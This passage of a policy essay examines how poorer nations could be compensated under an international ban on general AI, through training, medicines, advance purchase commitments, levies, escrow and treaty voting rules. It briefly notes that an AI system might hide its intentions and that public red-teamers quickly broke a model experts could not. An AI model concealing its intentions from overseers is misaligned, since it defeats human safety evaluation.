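Countries that receive chips also need people who can use them. The IAEA has long trained nuclear specialists from its member states, and governments could pay for similar courses in AI. But many graduates would leave. In 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still working there, according to figures that Dennis and colleagues cite. A ban might slow this emigration, because American companies could no longer hire graduates to build frontier models.

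Since the draft also bans teaching prohibited research, courses would have to focus on adapting, testing and using permitted AI. They could also teach people to inspect data centers. A country with its own inspectors would not have to rely on the United States and China to tell it whether others were obeying the ban.

### Medicines and the influenza framework

Poorer nations could also receive the things AI helps to make, such as vaccines and better seeds. A vaccine is useful even in a village without electricity, and sharing it doesn't help anyone build a superintelligence.

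Governments already have one working agreement on sharing benefits, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of a deadly bird flu virus to laboratories in the World Health Organization's network. It objected that foreign companies were using the samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The organization's members then negotiated the framework and adopted it in 2011.

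Under the World Health Organization's (WHO) Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, countries share flu virus samples, and companies that want to use them sign contracts with the WHO. Vaccine makers typically promise the WHO about a tenth of the vaccine they produce during a flu pandemic, some donated and some sold at affordable prices. Companies that use the WHO's flu laboratory network also pay a total of $28 million a year, mostly for preparations such as better laboratories in poorer countries. Companies have made these payments, but there has been no flu pandemic since the framework was adopted in 2011, so nobody knows whether the vaccines would arrive.

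Governments asked for more in the WHO Pandemic Agreement of May 2025. Participating manufacturers would provide 20 percent of their pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests to the WHO, at least half of them free. Negotiators left the details to an annex because they could not agree on them in time.

An AI treaty could copy the influenza contracts. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, officials could let a company exceed the training limit to develop medical technology. They could first require the company to sign a contract to reserve a tenth of any resulting medicine for poorer nations, or to license it to manufacturers in India. The company would still have most of its market, and poorer nations would not have to bargain over every new drug.

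This would work only if the obligation passed to everyone who used the discovery. A company that trains a protein model may sell access to a drug company, which may buy a design from a university and make the drug ten years later. Each of them would have to accept the obligation before receiving anything. Large biology models could also help someone design a dangerous virus, so officials would have to guard the models even though the medicines developed with them were safe to share.

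### Paying for a vaccine before it exists

Under the influenza framework, companies share products that they expect to sell anyway. An advance market commitment instead creates a market for products that poor people need but can't pay for. Donors promise to buy a vaccine at a set price, but only if a company makes one that works.

In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. Companies agreed to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and the fund doubled what they received for some of the early doses. The economist Michael Kremer, who helped design the scheme, and two colleagues estimated in 2020 that the vaccines had saved 700,000 lives.

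The commitment can't be credited with all of those lives, since Gavi might have bought the vaccines without it, and the $1.5 billion paid only part of their cost. Companies already sold one pneumococcal vaccine and were close to finishing others, so the scheme mainly persuaded them to build factories. A company that did not yet know how to make a vaccine would need a much larger promise, or grants for its early research.

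Commitments to pay for discoveries would suit a ban because donors would not have to know which discoveries need general AI. They could promise $3 billion for a tuberculosis vaccine and pay whether chemists found it alone or with specialised AI. If scientists found one quickly, poorer nations would get much of what they feared losing. If they failed, perhaps because the discovery needed general AI, the donors would keep their money and patients would get nothing. A fair treaty would therefore set a date after which any unspent money went to clinics.

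### Cash and who would pay it

Dennis and colleagues point out that money is more flexible than chips or software, because people can spend it on whatever they need most. A mother in Malawi, for example, might prefer a better roof to a chatbot. Cash also poses few security risks under a ban, as long as officials monitor chip sales.

Dividing the money is harder. Suppose rich countries paid $10 billion a year to the roughly 75 low- and lower-middle-income countries. If each country got an equal share, Malawi would receive about $130 million. If the money were divided equally among their four billion or so people, Malawi would receive about $55 million and India about $3.6 billion. Equal shares per person seem fairer, although India is richer than Malawi and can wait more easily. Dennis and colleagues also leave open whether to pay people directly. Officials could steal payments made through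 a government, while payments from abroad to every household might bypass an elected parliament.

The money could come from AI companies' earnings on permitted models, from a levy on computing, or from ordinary taxes. If a ban cut the world's spending on data centers from almost $1 trillion a year to $200 billion, a 2 percent levy on that spending would raise $4 billion a year. That is more than the $3 billion global fund UN Secretary-General Guterres called for in February 2026 to help developing countries build skills, data and computing power for AI. His fund would work equally well without a ban, so poorer nations might reasonably refuse to count it as payment for accepting one.

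Ordinary taxes would spread the cost across everyone who became safer. But in 2023, only five of the 31 rich donor countries that Dennis and colleagues mention gave more in aid than the UN's decades-old target of 0.7 percent of national income. The ozone treaty's fund did better partly because it had a limited list of factories to convert.

The table compares the different forms of sharing under a ban.

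| Form | Who provides it | Who receives it | Example of the cost | Effect on health or growth | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | AI companies, or a fund that buys licences | People with electricity and internet access | $240 million a year for a million subscriptions | Promising in schools, mixed for firms, unproven for patients' health | Moderate, and harder to control if people can download the model |
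| Computing power | Chip owners and governments | Universities, start-ups and ministries | $175 million to $263 million a year for 10,000 H100s | Local tools, if skilled staff are available | High without monitoring |
| Know-how | Universities, companies and international agencies | Students, officials and health workers | Mostly salaries and scholarships | Slow but lasting, unless trainees emigrate | Low for using AI, high for new training methods |
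| Medicines and other products | Manufacturers, paid partly by donors | Patients and farmers | $1.5 billion for the pneumococcal commitment | Large if a product works and reaches people | Low for the product, higher for some models that design it |
| Cash | Governments, or companies through a levy | Governments or households | $10 billion a year in the example above | Depends on how people spend it | Low |

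If poorer nations have no say in which benefits they receive, they could end up with whatever donors can most easily spare. A start-up in Bangalore would probably choose computing power, and a family in rural Malawi would probably choose medicine or cash, but AI companies would find it cheapest to give away software.

### What full compensation might cost

In the IMF's scenario of wide AI use, AI adds 4 percent to sub-Saharan Africa's output after ten years. The region now produces about $2 trillion a year, so the gain would be worth roughly $80 billion a year. A ban would remove only the part of that gain that needs prohibited AI.

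| Share of the gain that needs prohibited AI | Yearly loss | Loss per person | Compared with aid to the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8 billion | $6 | 13% |
| 50% | $40 billion | $31 | 67% |

The last column uses the roughly $60 billion in aid that the region received from all donors in 2023. Aid has fallen since then, partly because the United States closed its aid agency in 2025, so compensation would be larger relative to current aid than the column shows. At 10 percent, donors could compensate the whole region by reversing some of their recent cuts. At 50 percent, they would need to raise aid by two-thirds and keep it at that level.

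The payments could start small, because the gain would take ten years to build up. If the gain grew evenly and output otherwise stayed the same, the region would lose $44 billion over the decade at the lower share and $220 billion at the higher one. The 2 percent levy above would raise $40 billion in ten years, almost enough to cover the lower loss.

The share that needs prohibited AI is the most uncertain number in this calculation. Statisticians measure output and aid every year, though imperfectly. The 4 percent is a forecast, but economists can check parts of it by measuring how many firms use AI and how much time it saves them. As in the tuberculosis estimate, nobody can measure the share directly, because nobody can observe Africa both with and without a ban. The share also depends on where the treaty sets its limit and how much permitted AI improves afterwards.

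The share may well be low for this forecast, which depends mostly on wider use of existing AI. But the forecast therefore leaves out most of what general AI might do. If general AI would have raised the region's output by a fifth, the loss would be $400 billion a year, five times the whole gain in the table. Poorer nations would have a financial reason to argue for that figure, and the countries paying would have one to argue for $8 billion.

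Experience under a ban could help show how much poorer countries lose from it. If permitted AI had raised output by 3 percent after ten years, at most a quarter of the forecast gain could have required the AI that was banned. A treaty could start with modest payments and increase them if permitted AI did less than expected. But AI might do little because schools had no electricity, not because of the ban, and a government should not receive more compensation for neglecting its power lines. To avoid this, payments could depend on results in places that already had good electricity and internet access.

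None of this includes the value of avoiding a catastrophe, or effects on health, which may matter more than income. If the risk is high enough, poor people gain from the ban overall and nobody owes them compensation for a loss. They might still deserve a share of what everyone else gains.

### A claim on general AI if it is later allowed

Rich countries could also promise to give poorer ones a share of general AI itself if governments ever decide that someone can build it safely. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for lifting the restrictions they propose might be a cautious AI project that the whole world monitors. An older proposal describes what such a project could look like.

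In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single, highly secure international laboratory that would be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would prohibit everyone else from training models above about 10^24 FLOP, the same limit Scher and colleagues later chose. Any country could join, and all members would share the benefits.

The laboratory that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would begin with specialised AI for science, such as successors to AlphaFold, and look for medical breakthroughs. Researchers would check each result for danger before releasing it. Hausenloy and colleagues expect results to be easy to share because sharing information with one more country costs almost nothing. This applies to a drug's formula, but making the pills would still cost money. The laboratory would move on to general AI only if its systems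 proved safe enough, and its members would then divide the profits.

A complete ban would rule out this later stage, at least at first, but the laboratory could still do its medical work and keep a record of what each country was owed. The laboratory would also give poorer nations a share in something new, which neither old models nor cash would do. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that openness conflicts with security. They propose that many countries join the prohibition but only a few people do the most sensitive research, so a Malawian scientist might never be allowed into the laboratory, even though her government helped to protect it.

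A claim on the benefits of future general AI would have to specify more than "a fair share". It could give every member access at cost, free licences for medicines, or a fixed fraction of profits divided by population. Nobody would have to pay until general AI existed, so the claim would be easy to promise but worth little to people who are already old or ill. If the ban lasted 20 years, most people expected to live ten more years would die before it ended, while most of those expected to live 40 more would outlive it. Young people could reasonably accept a claim as part of their compensation, but sick people would need medicine and clinics now.

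A large claim could also weaken the ban. If Malawi stood to receive billions of dollars once general AI was legal, its government would have a reason to vote for lifting the ban before researchers were confident that the systems were safe. A yearly payment while the ban lasted would have the opposite effect, because governments would stop receiving it when the ban ended.

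## Whether promises of benefit-sharing would be kept

A poorer country that joined a ban would make its concessions immediately, but the money and medicines it was promised would arrive over decades. Suppose Malawi admits inspectors, outlaws prohibited research and turns away foreign AI companies in return for $100 million a year from the United States. In the fifth year, a new American government wants to cut spending. Malawi can't build general AI anyway, so the Americans would lose almost nothing by stopping the payments. Malawi's negotiators can foresee this, so they should value the promise at much less than $100 million a year.

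Promising to share benefits raises a commitment problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action, so that going back on it is impossible or costly. A commitment is credible if others believe it will be kept. Poorer countries have reasons to doubt such promises, including late climate finance, slow sharing of Covid-19 vaccines and the nuclear powers' unkept promise to disarm.

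In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Two of the difficulties they describe also apply to promises of money. The first is that power can shift, so a penalty that would hurt a country today may seem trivial once AI has made it far richer. The second is that intentions can change when governments do. If each American administration had a 90 percent chance of continuing the payments, the payments would have a 59 percent chance of lasting through five four-year terms.

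An effective ban would largely prevent the shift in power while it lasted, because no country would have general AI, but the problem would return when the ban ended. Yearly payments during a ban are therefore easier to enforce than a promised share of general AI afterwards, when the country that owed the share might no longer need anyone's goodwill.

### Before anyone knows who will lead

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that some sharing agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. The United States and China, for example, could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins. A country should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of them, because the first fifth matters more to it than the last. Once a country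 has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

The square-root scale used earlier for wellbeing gives a rough idea of when a leader would stop wanting a deal. Suppose the leader can either keep 80 percent of the benefits for certain or race for all of them and get nothing if it loses. The square root of 80 is about 8.9 and the square root of 100 is 10, so the leader should take the deal unless its chance of winning is above about 89 percent.

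A ban might keep the leader's confidence below that level for some time, because America's lead of a few months over China would mean little after 20 years without larger models. But the countries with the most chips and engineers would still expect to lead, and they would become more confident as the end of the ban approached and their companies prepared for it. Negotiators would therefore do better to settle the shares when they sign the ban than when governments are about to lift it.

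This argument applies more strongly to China than to Malawi. A deal with China protects the United States from China winning the AI race, but Malawi has no realistic chance of winning, so a deal with it offers no such protection. Malawi can offer only its help in enforcing the ban. Its bargaining power would be greatest before it signed, so it would need some way to make rich countries keep sharing the benefits afterwards.

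### Money paid in advance

Rich countries could pay the full amount at the start, but few finance ministers would agree to that. At a real interest rate of 3 percent, a fund paying out $10 billion a year for 20 years would need about $149 billion upfront, more than all the climate finance that rich countries reported for 2024. Recipient governments would also have less reason to keep admitting inspectors once they had the money.

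Since 2006, the International Finance Facility for Immunisation has let donor governments spread the cost of vaccine aid over many years. Donors sign legally binding pledges, some lasting 20 years, and the facility sells bonds backed by them. Gavi gets money for vaccines early, and the donors' later payments go to the bondholders. A donor that stopped paying would be letting down investors as well as poor children, and might find it harder to borrow. An AI treaty could raise money this way without weakening the ban, although spending more in the early years would leave less for later ones.

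Rich countries could also put money in escrow, where a neutral party holds it and releases it when agreed conditions are met. If they always kept $20 billion there, poorer countries would have two more years of payments after the donors stopped contributing. Patell and Guest see three difficulties with using escrow to prove restraint, which are deciding how large the deposit should be, deciding when to return it, and preventing its owner from taking it back by force. A donor might not need force if the money was in a bank under its own laws. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, most of it held in Europe.

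Patell and Guest suggest depositing AI chips as collateral instead. The United States could keep chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them. Chips in India or Kenya could back a promise of payments in the same way.

If the host seized the chips, the inspectors would have to stay, because the host could also use the chips to train a dangerous model. The treaty could let the host rent them out for permitted uses only, which would replace some of the missing money without weakening the ban. Chips also lose value within a few years, so the United States would have to keep replacing them, and it could break its promise by not doing so.

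### Payments that need no yearly vote

A levy that companies paid directly to the treaty body would not depend on a parliament approving aid every year. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body would have to approve every planned transfer of AI chips. It could withhold approval until the buyer had paid the levy. The payments would also help enforce the ban by providing another record of where chips went.

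But revenue from a levy can collapse even when everyone obeys the rules. The Adaptation Fund originally relied on a 2 percent share of the carbon credits issued for certain projects under the Kyoto Protocol. These credits sold for more than €20 in 2008 and less than €1 by the end of 2012, so the fund had to depend on donations from governments. A chip levy would likewise raise less if the treaty body cut chip production. Governments could promise to make up the difference, but poorer countries would then be relying on promises again.

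The voting rules would also affect whether the payments continued. The draft's Executive Council must adopt its budget by consensus, so if the council had to renew the payments every year, either the United States or China could end them by refusing to agree. Neither could lawfully end them alone if the payments instead continued until both governments voted to stop them.

Even that rule would offer little protection under the draft, because Article XIV lets the council revise the agreement. The two governments that owed the money could agree to delete the promise to pay it. Poorer countries would need a clause barring changes to the payment terms without the consent of the countries that receive the money.

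### Seats and votes

Votes would help poorer countries get paid if those votes controlled something the paying countries wanted. For example, poorer countries could vote on which companies may exceed the training limit to develop medicines. A company in Boston waiting for permission might then press the American government to pay what it owed. The drawback is that withholding permission might also delay medicine that poor patients need.

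Giving poorer countries this leverage over the safety limits would be more dangerous, because a government that needed money might agree to looser limits in return for an overdue payment. The draft gives them neither kind of vote. The council may invite other countries of its choice to join its debates, but it alone makes the decisions.

Taking away a country's vote may not make it pay what it owes. The United States stopped funding UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in 2011 after the agency admitted Palestine as a member. It lost its UNESCO vote in 2013 and did not resume funding until it rejoined in 2023. It would care much more about losing a vote on AI, but the other members could hardly run a ban without the country that has the most AI chips.

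### Obligations that lapse when payments stop

A treaty could also release poorer countries from their obligations if rich ones stopped paying. The United States and North Korea made a deal of this kind in 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two nuclear power reactors, the first due around 2003. The oil often came late, and builders did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. That autumn the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and restarted its plutonium reactor.

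North Korea's nuclear freeze had lasted eight years, and the threat to end it gave the United States a reason to deliver the benefits it had promised. But each side could accuse the other of breaking the deal first, and North Korea ended up with nuclear weapons. If an AI treaty failed in a similar way, the result could be a superintelligence.

A right to resume development, like a right of exit, would be of little use to Malawi but dangerous if India held it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses the objection that AI agreements are unstable because a country could gain an advantage by breaking them first. A right to resume would give that country a legal excuse to do so. A rich country that wanted to escape the ban could even stop paying, wait for India to resume, and then say that it had to do the same.

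India would also be in danger if it used the right after a rich country broke its promise to pay. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets members use sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes to stop someone from developing superintelligence.

Even if the treaty doesn't include a right to suspend obligations, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties can in some cases give members that right after another member's serious breach. Negotiators would need to specify that missed payments are never grounds for suspending the ban on dangerous training, and give poorer countries another remedy.

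World trade law offers one way to enforce promises of benefit-sharing. In 2013 the World Trade Organization authorised Antigua and Barbuda to suspend American copyrights and other intellectual property rights worth up to $21 million a year, because the United States had unlawfully restricted its online gambling companies. Similarly, if a country failed to make its payments under an AI treaty, the treaty could let poorer countries make medicines patented by that country's companies, up to the value of the missing payments. This would help patients and leave the ban intact. But Antigua has not used its right, and it depends heavily on American tourists. A country such as Malawi might be just as reluctant to anger a large donor, and it would probably need Indian factories to make the medicines.

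### How the ban would end

Poorer countries can't know whether a payment is fair unless they know how long the ban might last. Ten billion dollars a year might be enough to compensate for a five-year delay in new medicines but far too little if the ban became permanent. The original agreement should therefore state the conditions for ending the ban.

Finke compares possible conditions for raising a limit on training. He rates each on how accurately it would show that the danger had fallen, how easily countries could verify it, how much national sovereignty it would preserve, and how well earlier treaties support it.

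| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
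| Progress in safety and preparedness, including expert consensus | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A later body sets the conditions | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Everyone can tell when a fixed term has ended, but AI may still be unsafe on that date. Companies that expected the ban to end could also spend its last months preparing to race. Expert consensus would be a more accurate test of safety, although governments might disagree with the experts about which dangers matter. One government might worry mainly about unemployment and another about losing control of AI. A right to withdraw protects a country's independence, but a country may leave for reasons unrelated to safety.

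Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for continuing AI development, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could also withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke includes this right only because a country outside the agreement might catch up.

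He assumes that the members are China and the NATO countries, none of which is a poorer nation. If poorer nations joined with full votes, they could use a review every few years to demand missing payments before agreeing to extend the ban. But a quarrel over money could end the ban while general AI was still dangerous. Members could avoid this by letting the training limit continue automatically while privileges, such as exceptions for commercial projects, lapsed until the debt was paid.

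Patients would also lose much less time under a five-year agreement than under one lasting decades. Scher and colleagues would accept a longer wait, and their draft has no expiry date.

### Whether a pause would become permanent

Some opponents of a long pause fear that governments would never lift it. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany shut its oldest reactors for what was meant to be three months. They never reopened, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. The temporary shutdown doesn't fully explain the phase-out, because an earlier government had already planned one.

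AI development could be especially hard to restart because nobody may be able to prove that a system isn't hiding its intentions. If chips and better training methods accumulated during the pause, lifting it could also cause a sudden jump in ability, so every extra year might make governments more afraid to end it. The draft's limits on research would reduce this problem, but its supervised factories could still add to the stock of chips.

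Other pauses have ended. Biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them under safety rules after a conference the next year. In 2014 the American government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it allowed funding again. These researchers had laboratories designed to contain the danger, but nobody has shown that a laboratory could contain a superintelligence.

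The treaties in Finke's survey suggest that a ban might also collapse early. Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Both treaties ended because a great power wanted to build more weapons. So there is a serious risk that an AI ban would be permanent, but the record doesn't show that this is the most likely outcome.

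A permanent ban would be worst for poorer countries if the payments stopped. Payments that rose every year would give rich countries a reason to review the ban, but would also give the recipients a reason to prolong it. A treaty could instead promise payments for 20 years, even if the ban ended after 10. Then no government would gain or lose that money by voting to lift the ban early.

### Who should decide that general AI is safe enough

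Experts can estimate how likely general AI is to cause a catastrophe, but they have no special authority to say how much risk everyone else should accept. Finke suggests that a council of experts could estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the restrictions. The council could also judge whether researchers had solved particular safety problems.

Even careful tests can mislead such a council. In an experiment Finke describes, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none found a method that worked on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people found one within five days. Companies would have an enormous financial incentive to pass whatever test was required for general AI to be allowed, so poorer countries should be able to appoint some of the experts and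 pay them from the treaty's budget.

Once the experts have given their estimate, a poorer country's vote should count as much as a rich one's, because its people have as much to lose from extinction. The treaty could require a majority of rich countries and a majority of poorer ones, as the ozone treaty's fund does when its members can't agree. This would avoid giving each country a veto, which would let one government prolong the ban forever.

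Suppose the experts put the remaining risk at 2 percent. Rich countries might accept it because their citizens would get new medicines quickly. Poorer countries could refuse until they had a binding agreement on access, since the same gamble is worse for people who might never get the medicines. Unlike selling votes for a looser limit, refusing would keep the ban in place while they negotiated. But the delay could harm the sick people whose access these governments were trying to secure.

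### Whether payment makes a ban legitimate

Compensation can address the complaint that a ban burdens poorer countries too heavily, but it doesn't give them a say. Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could move chips into monitored facilities by using its power to take private property for public purposes with fair payment. An American owner who thought the payment too low could go to court or vote against the government, but under Scher and colleagues' draft, Malawi would have no court to appeal to and no vote on the council.

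A critic could call payments to poorer countries for accepting a ban a bribe. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rises by 59 percent when it holds a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, which suggests that the United States pays for influence there. A dictator might accept an AI ban in exchange for aid and spend the money on his police. His people would then lose the benefits of general AI and get nothing in return.

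Payment can also come with threats. In 1990 Yemen voted in the Security Council against authorising war with Iraq, and the United States soon cut about $70 million in aid. For AI, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses a plan under which certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. According to the paper, this would be a powerful incentive to join if the leading countries took part.

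Supporters of compensation can reply that a bribe rewards an official for neglecting a duty, whereas compensation makes up for a loss. If a ban did cost Malawi $100 million a year, refusing to pay would make the ban more unfair. Publishing the payment formula and requiring parliament's approval would make corruption harder.

Whether the money amounts to pressure depends on what happens to a country that refuses. If Malawi could refuse and keep everything it had before, the money would be a genuine offer. Under the draft, however, it would lose access to AI chips. Scher and colleagues can defend this as a precaution, because unsupervised chips could endanger everyone. That is a good reason to deny Malawi a large unmonitored cluster of chips, but it wouldn't justify cutting food aid or taking a permitted chatbot away from its hospitals.

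The hardest case is a country that refuses both the money and the ban. If Malawi's parliament rejected the treaty and other countries enforced it anyway, full compensation might leave Malawians no poorer, but they would still have been overruled. In the same way, a fire brigade may force a man out of a house that is about to explode. The justification is the danger to him and his neighbours, not the hotel room the city may owe him. The weaker the evidence of danger, the harder it is to justify overruling Malawi, even with generous payments. A vote at the first review would at least let Malawians reconsider the ban once they knew whether the money had come.
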